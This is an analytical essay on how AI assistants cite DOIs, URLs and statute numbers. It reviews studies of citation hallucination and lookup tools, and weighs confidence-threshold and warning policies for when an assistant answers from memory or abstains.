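Yamashita and colleagues published "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy" in a 2016 supplement to the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. Its DOI is 10.1200/jco.2016.34.2_suppl.426. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5 for this reference with web search switched on. It gave 10.1111/iju.13054, which is the DOI of "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", another 2016 article by the same first author, in the *International Journal of Urology*.

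A careful lookup starts by sending the title to a register such as Crossref. The register returns candidate records, each with a title, authors, a year and a DOI, and both of Yamashita's articles could be among them. The assistant then compares the records with the request. The first author and the year are the same for both articles, so the title has to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch compare titles by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two titles share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

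$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the sets of words in the two titles, leaving out common words such as "of". If "after" also counts as a common word, the two titles share two words out of eleven, which gives a similarity of 0.18, compared with 1 for the right article. Rao and Callison-Burch reject any record that scores below 0.3, so the wrong article would fail.

Finally, the assistant copies the DOI from the record into its answer unchanged. It makes a large difference whether the model or ordinary software does the copying. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. He compared three set-ups and ran the experiment three times. In the first set-up, the model could only search the web.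 In the other two, it could search DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In one of these the model typed out the reference itself, and in the other it had software export the record to a file.

| Set-up | Every field correct | Some fields missing or wrong | Wrong paper | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 28.2% | 23.1% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| DBLP, model types the reference | 47.1% | 36.5% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
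| DBLP, software exports the record | 82.7% | 0% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

With DBLP, the model found the right paper about 83% of the time, whether it typed the reference itself or exported the record. When it typed the reference, it often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers, but it didn't enter wrong values. With only web search, it did enter wrong values, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad. The exported records were certain to match the correct answers whenever the model found the right paper, because Szeider also took those answers from DBLP.

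Better copying did not help in the 15% to 19% of cases in which the model chose the wrong paper. Szeider attributes these errors to the descriptions, because a description like "Chaki ieee25" can fit several papers. In his experiment the model had to pick one without help, but in a conversation it could show the user the candidates and ask. It may also have to say which version it means, because a preprint and the journal article that follows it usually have different DOIs.

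### Why web search is not enough

Many assistants can search the web, but searching doesn't guarantee that the identifiers in an answer come from the results. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with 931 papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and one or two authors' names, and asked for a BibTeX entry, a plain-text reference in which each detail has its own field. All the models could use their makers' search tools.

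The papers fell into three groups. The popular ones were the most cited from 2010 to 2022, and the models had probably seen them many times in training. The low-citation papers, from 2015 to 2025, were in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference. The recent ones appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly too late to be in the models' training data.

Rao and Callison-Burch checked nine fields in each of the 2,793 entries: publication type, author, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI. They labelled each field as correct, missing, partially correct, fabricated, substituted or not applicable. A shortened author list, for instance, counts as partially correct, and a value from another version of the paper counts as substituted. They used fixed matching rules to label 93.6% of the applicable fields and another language model to label the rest.

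| Papers | Number | DOI correct | All fields correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 393 | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| Low-citation | 347 | 73.0% | 82.0% |
| Recent | 191 | 52.2% | 65.0% |
| All | 931 | 75.5% | 83.6% |

Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% partially correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% substituted. Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field.

The models handled DOIs better than the figures suggest. In 16.0% of cases they gave no DOI, which is closer to declining than to guessing. About 90% of the DOIs they did give were correct. Some of the others were probably preprint DOIs for the right paper, which the judging model tended to label as substitutions. A human reviewer checked 76 of the disputed DOIs and disagreed with the judging model on 29, all for this reason. Even so, an error rate near 10% is high for strings the models could have copied from a register.

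The models searched for 97.4% of entries, so a failure to search can't be the main reason for their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the reference from memory instead of copying what it found. One of Gemini's errors fits this explanation. For a well-known 2012 conference paper on pages 548 to 556, it gave pages 539 to 547, a range of the right length that starts nine pages too early. But the search tools don't show whether a model copied a particular field from a web page, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

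Slow indexing probably explains part of the drop for recent papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers. Its training data ends in October 2024, so neither group can have been in it. The quality of the search tool may also matter. The accuracy of Gemini, which uses Google's, was only 9.7 percentage points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower.

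Most of the 1,372 faulty entries had only one or two bad fields, and the model clearly described a different paper in only 14. But when the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time, and when the year was wrong, 91% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend comparing the author, venue and year to catch entries for the wrong paper. In the Yamashita example, only the venue would have revealed the error.

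### Fetching the record with software

Rao and Callison-Burch built a small program called clibib so that the model doesn't have to write references itself. The program takes a DOI or a similar identifier and fetches the matching record through the Zotero Translation Server, which draws on Crossref and other databases. The retrieval is deterministic, meaning the identifier alone determines which record comes back, and no model writes any part of the record.

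The researchers tried two ways of combining clibib with a model. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib alongside web search, and had to find the paper, fetch the record and write the entry in one process. The models' average field accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but they also introduced errors into 4.8% of the previously correct fields.

In the second version, software fetched the record and checked its title. The model then received its own earlier entry and the fetched record, and had to merge them without any tools, preferring the database's values if both entries described the same paper. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models spoiled only 0.8% of correct fields. Gemini took part only in this version, because Google's interface didn't allow its search and outside tools in the same request. The advantage doesn't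 depend on Gemini, because GPT-5 and Claude also spoiled fewer correct fields in this version than in the combined one (1.0% compared with 4.3% for GPT-5, and 0.4% compared with 5.3% for Claude).

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating search from revision works better because the model has only one task at a time, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. In the separate version, the software appears to have looked papers up by the URL or DOI stored in the test data, and to have used the title only if it had neither. In the combined version, the models had to find the papers themselves. This difference could explain why GPT-5 repaired 57.1% of its substituted fields in the separate version but only 15.1% in the combined one. An assistant asked for a DOI would also have to find the paper itself, because the user doesn't supply the DOI. The 78.3% figure is therefore good evidence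 that a model can merge a correct record into a draft, but weak evidence that it can find the record.

Many of the correct answers came from the Zotero server, which clibib also uses, so clibib might have looked more accurate than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis for the three subjects in which they had checked answers against other databases where possible, and the gains were slightly larger. The shared source is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

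A request for a DOI alone doesn't need the merging step. Once the assistant has identified the right record, software can insert the DOI into the answer, much as software exported whole records in Szeider's best set-up.

### Dead and invented links

A link that fails today may have worked last year, which makes invented web addresses harder to identify. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to tell old links from invented ones. They requested each URL and counted it as dead if it returned an error or didn't connect, except when the page refused access, since publishers often block automated visitors. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive held a copy of the page and as hallucinated if it didn't.

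They applied this test to reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in response to 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were models with web access, and two were "deep research" agents, which search many times before writing a long report. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented.

The dead links had different causes in different systems. For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead page, which suggests that the models made those addresses up. OpenAI's research agent had a higher share of dead links than any of those models, at 10.1%, but about two thirds of those were stale. Rao and colleagues report that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. That result depends entirely on Google's agent, which had the highest rate of all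 and supplied most of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links.

The archive test misclassifies both real and invented addresses. It counts a real page's address as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues consider their rates conservative overall because they left out many links whose status was unclear.

Newer assistants seem to do better. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. For each assistant, at most about 5% of the cited URLs came from outside its search results, and the same kind of archive test classed only 1% to 2% as invented. Some of those were probably real pages that the archive had missed, because they appeared in the search results and a search engine is unlikely to list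 a page that never existed.

An assistant can follow the provenance rule, copying every link faithfully from its search results, and still pass on dead ones. Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 URLs from three models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields, taking them from the search tools' lists of results rather than from the answers. Of these URLs, 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

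To correct such links, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a tool that classifies a URL as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures leave out substitutions, which urlhealth can't catch, and the 10% to 20% of links it couldn't classify. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 similar links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, another one or two of every hundred links in the final answers were dead. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links weren't live.

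### What lookup costs

How long a lookup takes depends on how the assistant does it. To write one BibTeX entry, GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 web sources, compared with ten for Claude and eight for Gemini. Querying a register directly may take only one request. Much of the checking doesn't need a language model. When Paul raised the cost of verifying citations, Claude Fable suggested that an ordinary script could check the links and quotations and pass only the doubtful cases to the model.

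Some assistants have no network access and can only look things up in what they have stored locally. Fischer and colleagues tested Munin on 199 questions about papers in its own library, with and without a network connection. With its main model, Qwen3.8, it answered 87.4% correctly online and 66.3% offline. Most of the difference came from questions it declined to answer, which rose from 7.5% to 27.6%. The answers it did give were almost as reliable offline, with 91.7% correct compared with 94.6% online, so it did not guess much more. However, the test used multiple-choice questions about the papers' content, not requests for DOIs.

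An assistant with neither tools nor a local library needs another policy. Models are still poor at recalling references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references without web search. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that only about 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers cited by biomedical research agents were invented. The tasks differed, so tools may not account for the whole gap. But the invented identifiers fit the provenance rule well. One model, GLM-5.1, invented far more than the others, mainly clinical trial numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge".

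Registers have gaps, which tend to be largest for new work. When Rao and Callison-Burch let the models call clibib, 11.1% of lookups found no record. The share was 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% in artificial intelligence, where many workshop papers and preprints have no indexed DOI. Models also recall recent papers least accurately, so lookup and memory often fail on the same papers.

Existing records can also be wrong. Fischer and colleagues stopped using one large scholarly database to repair author names because 3 of the 16 records they checked listed the wrong authors. They also found that PDF-reading software sometimes picks up a DOI from a paper's reference list instead of the paper's own. An assistant that copies a DOI from a web page could make the same mistake and still satisfy the provenance rule. Munin checks for this by comparing the register's title for the DOI with the title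 printed on the paper.

A failed request doesn't prove that an identifier is invented. *OpenBioRQ*'s first count of invented identifiers was more than ten times too high because it included requests that the registers had refused for arriving too fast. An assistant that made the same mistake would tell the user that a real trial or paper didn't exist. Web pages are often unavailable too. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tried to download the 396,670 pages that ten AI models had cited, using a crawler that obeyed websites' rules for automated visitors, and obtained only 58.3%.

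A more serious difficulty is that a search can return invented references, which now appear in published papers and Google Scholar. An assistant that copies one exactly satisfies the provenance rule, because every character came from a tool result. The rule therefore works best if it also specifies which tools count. A DOI should come from the register that holds its record, and a reference found elsewhere should be used only as a search query. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked AI-generated references in roughly this way, by fetching the Crossref record for each DOI and comparing its title, first author, year and journal with the reference. It found that in some references the DOI and the link led to different papers.

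### When an assistant can skip the lookup

A lookup adds nothing if the user has supplied the identifier and only wants it reformatted, or if a fixed rule produces it from something in the conversation, as with arXiv's DOIs. It is harder to decide whether a lookup is needed for a famous paper, because the model may well produce its DOI correctly from memory.

Whether a lookup is worth its cost depends on how much it improves the answer. Suppose the model would be right from memory with probability *p* and after a lookup with probability *q*. If a wrong identifier costs *k* and a lookup costs *c*, the lookup pays when

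$$c < k\,(q - p)$$

If a lookup raises the chance of a correct DOI from 90% to 99%, for example, it is worth doing as long as a wrong DOI is more than about 11 times as bad as the inconvenience of the lookup. That condition is easy to meet when the lookup is a brief automatic query and the error could end up in a published paper.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of the 931 papers. It was selective, since 48 of the 49 were popular papers, but only 85.1% of the fields in these entries were correct, compared with 91.7% for all of its entries on popular papers. If GPT-5 had skipped the search only when it could recall the details correctly, the unsearched entries should have been more accurate than the rest. The sample is small, and nobody knows how well GPT-5 would have done on these 49 papers with a search. The 85.1% figure also covers all nine fields, so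 it doesn't show how many of the DOIs were right. Still, the result gives little reason to trust GPT-5's decision to rely on memory.

Amani and colleagues take a more favourable view of models' decisions about whether to search. They sent 1,000 prompts from real users to four models and had another model grade the replies. Replies scored higher for factual accuracy when the model chose not to search than when it searched. They conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need a search. But the prompts that models answered without searching may have been easier, and Amani and colleagues didn't test whether a search would have improved those replies. The prompts also covered everyday use in general, where a reply can be mostly right in a way that a DOI can't.

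A developer who wants a lookup every time can't rely on instructions alone. Amani and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions, and on 478 with the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. With those same instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140. Training can change how readily a model calls a tool, but software can also start the lookup automatically whenever a user asks for a DOI, so that the lookup doesn't depend on the model.

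## The case for answering when the model is confident enough

Some identifiers appear so often in training text that a model can give them correctly without a lookup. Supporters of a confidence threshold want the assistant to give those from memory and to abstain when it is less sure.

Section 230, the provision of United States law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, is an easy case. People usually refer to it by its number. Suppose a student asks for that number and the assistant has no search tool. Under a strict ban on recalled identifiers, the assistant would have to describe the law and send the student elsewhere for a number that thousands of news articles have printed. Refusing would protect nobody, and the singleton theorem gives no reason to expect an error on such a common fact.

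Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid such refusals. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, its *Model Release Notes* listed fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats among the improvements.

### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

OpenAI sets out this position in some detail in its Model Spec. The October 2025 version gives an assistant that isn't confident of an answer three options: use a tool to find out more, hedge the answer, or explain that it can't give a confident one. As a rule of thumb, the assistant should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This matters more when the model is less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm.

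The assistant should also leave out an uncertain detail if the response doesn't need it. This could avoid many refusals, because someone who asks what to read on a subject hasn't necessarily asked for DOIs.

OpenAI recommends approximating numbers. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the assistant should answer "over 100" or give a range, not "127". But an approximate identifier, such as a rough section number, is not usable, so the assistant has to give the whole identifier or withhold it.

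Two of OpenAI's examples concern MD5, a standard procedure that turns any text into a 32-character string called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", the assistant should answer 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. If a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", the assistant should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool such as the md5 command.

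OpenAI grades several possible replies to requests for the hashes of "hello" and "gremlin". For "hello", the assistant can give the correct hash alone, or add that a dedicated tool is the best way to compute hashes but that this one is widespread on the web. Introducing the correct hash with "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault, and giving any other hash is a violation. For "gremlin", both bad replies give the hash of "hello" instead, and OpenAI considers the one without "I believe" worse.

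Both requests ask for the output of the same procedure, in the same format, for a single English word. A model can't work out either hash from other hashes it has seen, because they follow no pattern it could learn. To compute either one, it would have to carry out the same 64 steps of binary arithmetic. The main difference is that programming tutorials have repeatedly printed the hash of "hello". Comparing the two requests therefore separates the effect of repetition in the training text from other things that can make a question easy, such as its subject or format.

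The comparison also applies to DOIs with random suffixes, which are just as unpredictable to a model that hasn't memorised them. But it applies only to answers from memory. A model that can run code can compute the hash of "gremlin", and one that reasons at length might work it out without code.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
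3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

An assistant doesn't know for certain whether its answer is right, so answering, with or without a hedge, risks an outcome that OpenAI ranks below not answering for the chance of one that it ranks above. The ranking doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, because it doesn't show how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The assistant should guess often if the difference is slight and hardly ever if it is large.

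### Later versions and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least three times since October 2025. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before they answer. It also clarified how an assistant should handle false premises, such as a request for the DOI of an article that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the newest version, dated 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

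In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The older hash examples have the same weakness. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so a guess for "gremlin" has practically no chance of being right, while a model that has seen the hash of "hello" thousands of times is almost sure to get it right. Nearly any sensible policy would handle both correctly. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec's examples often involve hard prompts near an important decision boundary. A DOI that the model has seen a few times and would get right 60% of the time would be much closer to such a boundary.

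Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives more general guidance. Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, admit when it doesn't know something, and avoid sounding more or less certain than it is. Anthropic also holds that failing to help has real downsides and isn't a safe default. A model that met this standard would give the hash of "hello" plainly and admit that it didn't know the hash of "gremlin", so the two companies agree on the easy cases.

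OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ more in form. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's examples give outsiders specific replies to check, while Anthropic's standard is harder for them to check because it depends on how confident the model really is. Claude Code's rule on URLs shows that Anthropic doesn't rely on calibration alone for web addresses.

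In the October 2025 guidance, OpenAI requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't specify a numerical threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model's best candidate for an identifier is right. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the error penalty. On average, answering earns

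$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)\left(p - \frac{L}{1+L}\right)$$

Since abstaining earns nothing, the assistant should answer when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. The table shows how *t* rises with the penalty, and the expected score for answering when a model is 80% likely to be right.

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score at *p* = 0.8 | Better choice at *p* = 0.8 |
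|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Even a wild guess is worth making if a benchmark takes no points off for errors. With a penalty of one point per error, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The rule is much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems, such as those that read printed characters, that can reject an input instead of classifying it. If the system's probabilities are correct, the best policy is to reject an input whenever its most probable classification falls below a fixed probability. No other policy makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

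The threshold rule uses the same trade-off as Demir's comparison, with *L* in place of *k*, but applies it to each request separately. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests for DOIs, half for famous papers and half for obscure ones. It is right 98% of the time on the famous papers and 2% of the time on the obscure ones. With a penalty of 3, it would lose 100 points by answering everything and earn nothing by declining everything. If it answered only the requests about famous papers, it would get 49 right and one wrong, and earn 46 points.

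In this example, the assistant answers 50% of requests (its coverage), and 98% of those answers are right (its selective accuracy). The gain depends entirely on telling the two groups of requests apart. A model that gave every request the average probability of 0.5 would never reach the threshold of 0.75, so it would refuse every request, just as it would under a flat rule.

A score of 0 is too low for an abstention that helps the user find the identifier. If the assistant supplies the title and names the right register, and this help is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes

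$$t = \frac{L+a}{L+1}$$

For example, with a penalty of 1 and help worth half a point, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The more helpful the assistant can be when it declines, the surer it should be before it answers from memory. If it has a lookup tool, it should compare the recalled answer with what the tool would find, and the threshold may then be so high that memory is rarely good enough.

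### A reading list, a court filing and a payment

The penalties in these three cases are illustrations, not measurements.

A student wants the DOI of an article for a private reading list. If the DOI is wrong, the student will probably notice on opening the link and search for the title instead. Losing a minute this way is about as bad as the right DOI is useful, so the penalty might be 1 and the threshold 0.5.

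If a lawyer needs a statute number for a court filing and the penalty is 9, the assistant should answer when it is more than 90% likely to be right. But at 90%, one number in ten would be wrong, which few lawyers would accept. The formula can also be used to work out the penalty from a person's tolerance for error. Accepting at most one wrong number in 20 implies a penalty of 19, and accepting at most one in 100 implies a penalty of 99. Courts have imposed fines and costs for invented citations, so 99 seems closer to the right penalty for court filings.

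A customer asks an AI assistant for the account number for a payment. International bank account numbers contain check digits, so software will reject most invented ones, but it will accept a real number that belongs to someone else. If the payment goes to that account, the customer may never get the money back. With a penalty of 999 points for a wrong answer and a reward of one point for a right one, the threshold for answering is 99.9% confidence. To show that a model is that reliable at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 right answers in a row, which would be just enough. In practice, the model should decline here under both the threshold rule and the flat rule.

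### Stakes that the user doesn't mention

People seldom explain why they want an identifier. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, how the user will apply the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. When a developer connects the model to other software, the assistant may not know whether a person will see the answer. The software may also accept only a bare identifier, so the assistant can't hedge or ask a question.

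An assistant that can't tell serious uses from casual ones has to use the average penalty. Suppose nine out of ten people who ask for a statute number are just curious, with a penalty of 1, and the tenth will put it in a court filing, with a penalty of 99. The average is 10.8, which gives a threshold of about 0.92. The nine curious people lose many useful answers because a threshold of 0.5 would have suited them, yet 0.92 is still too low for the tenth. A few serious uses can therefore raise the threshold a lot without fully protecting the people who need it to be high.

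The conversation sometimes suggests how the user will use the identifier. A user who has pasted in a draft motion probably wants the number for a court filing. OpenAI's October 2026 version contains a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America. Mowshowitz notes that it also warns against overgeneralising from such evidence. For example, a lawyer may ask about a statute out of curiosity, and a student may be helping a relative with a real case.

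The assistant could also ask what the identifier is for. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance advises it to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and gives financial transactions as an example where a mistake may be irreversible. Asking is clearly worthwhile before a payment, but for a DOI, explaining why they need it could take the user about as long as looking it up.

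A developer can instead fix the penalty for each type of identifier in advance, such as a low one for the dates of famous events and a very high one for bank details. OpenAI argues more generally that when a model has little context, detailed guidance makes its replies to similar prompts vary less and its behaviour easier to understand. But fixing penalties by type makes the threshold rule similar to the flat rule, which also needs exceptions by type. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the types in between, such as DOIs and statute numbers, where the model knows some identifiers well and others hardly at all.

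### Answers that outlive the request

Even a user who states the purpose honestly may later reuse the identifier for something more serious. A DOI from a private reading list can end up in a thesis and then in a journal article. The student who copies it usually won't copy the assistant's remark that it was only fairly sure, and months later may not remember that the DOI came from an assistant. A penalty for a wrong identifier is therefore too low if it counts only the first use.

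It is also too low if it counts only harm to the person who asked. In its October 2025 guidance on uncertainty, OpenAI describes the impact of an error as its potential consequences "to the user", which leaves out other people, such as a judge who has to look for a case that doesn't exist. The values in the October 2026 version are broader and include accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions and attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

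Supporters of a threshold can reply that these are reasons to raise the penalty rather than abandon the rule. They are right, but nobody has measured how often people reuse a recalled identifier or how much harm the later errors cause. Without those measurements, developers can set the penalty low to limit refusals or high to avoid scandal, and nobody can show that either choice is wrong.

### Repeated errors and outdated identifiers

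Repetition makes a model likely to give the string that other people have written, which isn't always the right one. Many writers refer to "section 230 of the Communications Decency Act", but that act has no section 230. Congress used it in 1996 to add section 230 to the Communications Act of 1934. A model that has seen the popular version thousands of times may repeat it with great confidence.

Identifiers also change. Until 2014, section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting, was section 1973 of title 42 of the United States Code. The editors of the code then moved it to section 10301 of title 52. Decades of court decisions and articles contain the old number, so a model could reproduce it exactly and still give a lawyer an outdated citation. Under OpenAI's guidance, an assistant asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web, and answering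 with a precise figure from the 2022 census counts as a violation because the figure is probably out of date. The hash of "hello" will never change, so it is an unusually favourable example for recall.

In the threshold rule, *p* must therefore be the probability that the identifier is correct now, not the probability that the model remembers its training text correctly. The two differ only slightly for historical dates, but more for email addresses, web addresses and statute numbers.

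The stakes also determine how accurately a model must estimate *p*. With a penalty of 1, a model that answers when its true chance of being right is 40% loses only 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of 99, a model that estimates its chance at 99.5% when the true figure is 90% loses 9 points on average each time it answers. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for a reading list, but a court filing requires a model that can tell 90% from 99%. Whether any model can do that for identifiers has to be tested.

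## The case for answering with a warning

A confidence threshold requires the assistant to guess how serious a user's purpose is. Supporters of warnings would leave that judgement to the user. An assistant that is 80% sure of a statute number can give it and add that it comes from memory and may be wrong. A lawyer can then check the number before citing it, and someone who is just curious can accept the risk. If the assistant declined, both would have to search without a lead, even though the assistant had a number that was probably right.

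An uncertain identifier is a useful lead if checking it is easier than finding the right one. Statute numbers make good leads. Someone who looks for fair use in section 106 of the United States copyright statute will find it in the next section. A wrong DOI with a random suffix doesn't help the reader find the right one. A reader who has the article's title can find the right DOI by searching for the title, almost as quickly as they could check the one they were given.

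Checking some identifiers can itself cause harm. The obvious way to check a recalled address for a bank's login page is to open it, which is what an attacker who has registered that address wants. Calling a phone number to check it may reach a stranger.

### Forms of warning

The least specific warning is a general notice, such as the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It applies equally to every reply, so it doesn't show the reader what to check.

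A mark beside the string, such as "unverified" after a DOI, is more precise than a general warning. Software can add it to any identifier that appears in neither the user's messages nor a tool result, much as Munin does for DOIs. The software doesn't need to estimate the model's confidence.

An assistant can also state how confident it is in the identifier, either in words ("I think it's section 107") or as a number ("70% sure"). Researchers have tried highlighting the individual tokens that a model is unsure of. In the DOI of the *Nature* article on hallucination, this might mark only the last few characters. But one wrong character makes a DOI useless, so the reader still has to check the whole string.

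The assistant can also give a partial answer, with the author, title and year but no DOI. In the literature reviews that Linardon and colleagues collected, GPT-4o got the DOI wrong more than twice as often as the title, so a partial answer keeps the more reliable part of the reference. Defenders of a flat rule recommend much the same reply, but the reply still needs a warning if the model chose which work to cite.

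### Anthropic's citation notice

Anthropic once required a warning with every reference. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that in August 2024 the company began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The first published prompts are dated 12 July 2024. They don't apply to products that other developers build on Claude.

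According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to add a notice whenever it mentioned a particular article, paper or book. The notice had to say that Claude couldn't look references up and "may hallucinate citations", so the user should check them. Anthropic kept this instruction in the September, October and November versions, and also used it for Claude 3.5 Haiku in October.

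Another instruction covered obscure information, the kind "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". If a user asked for it, Claude had to end its reply with a reminder that it might hallucinate. Such information closely resembles the singleton facts in the theorem that Kalai and colleagues published later. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic added that the model should omit the reminder if the information probably appeared online many times, even if the subject was obscure. The reminder was therefore fairly selective, whereas the citation notice also applied to famous works.

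The notice also had to be balanced against the demand for short replies. Under the October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model had to include the notice after every citation, but it also had to avoid adding too many caveats and limit them to one sentence per reply.

Anthropic replaced the notice when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. If someone asked for papers, books or articles on a niche topic, Claude now had to describe what it knew about the topic without "citing particular works", and explain that it couldn't share such details without search or a database. Claude therefore had to decline to give the references it was most likely to get wrong, instead of giving them with a warning, and it no longer had to add a warning to well-known ones. The reminder about obscure subjects remained. By 22 May 2025, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 contained none of these rules.

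Under Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), as of November 2026, Claude should admit when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true and suggest turning on web search, but keep caveats brief. The old notice would often be false today, because users can give Claude access to search. Anthropic is stricter about children's non-prescription medicines. If Claude can't find the product's label, it must not give a dose from memory, even with a warning, because a small error can harm an infant.

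The published prompts may not be complete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt didn't mention. According to the model's reply, it also received unpublished blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citations. If that is right, those blocks could still contain a rule on citations. The archive also doesn't show whether users of the 2024 models followed the advice to double-check.

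### When a warning is the best choice

We can work out the value of a warning by adding it to the threshold rule as a third option. The scores below are illustrative, but they follow OpenAI's ranking of the outcomes.

- A right identifier without a warning earns 1 point.
- A right identifier with a warning earns 0.8, because the user spends time checking it.
- No answer earns 0.
- A wrong identifier with a warning loses 1, because the user wastes a check.
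- A wrong identifier without a warning loses 9.

If the model is right with probability *p*, the average scores are

$$\text{plain answer: } p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

$$\text{warned answer: } 0.8p - (1-p) = 1.8p - 1$$

The warned answer beats declining when *p* is above 1/1.8, or about 56%. The plain answer beats the warned one when *p* is above 8/8.2, or about 98%. The assistant should therefore decline below 56%, warn between 56% and 98%, and answer plainly above that. Without the option of a warning, it would have to decline whenever *p* was below 90%.

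All this assumes that users check what the assistant warns them about. Suppose they ignore the warning and use the identifier anyway. A wrong one then costs 9 points with or without the warning, and the average score for a warned answer falls to

$$0.8p - 9(1-p) = 9.8p - 9$$

A warned answer always scores lower than a plain one, so a warning is never the best choice, and declining is best up to 90%. Even if a right answer still earned the full point for people who ignore the warning, since they lose no time checking, the warned answer would only equal the plain one.

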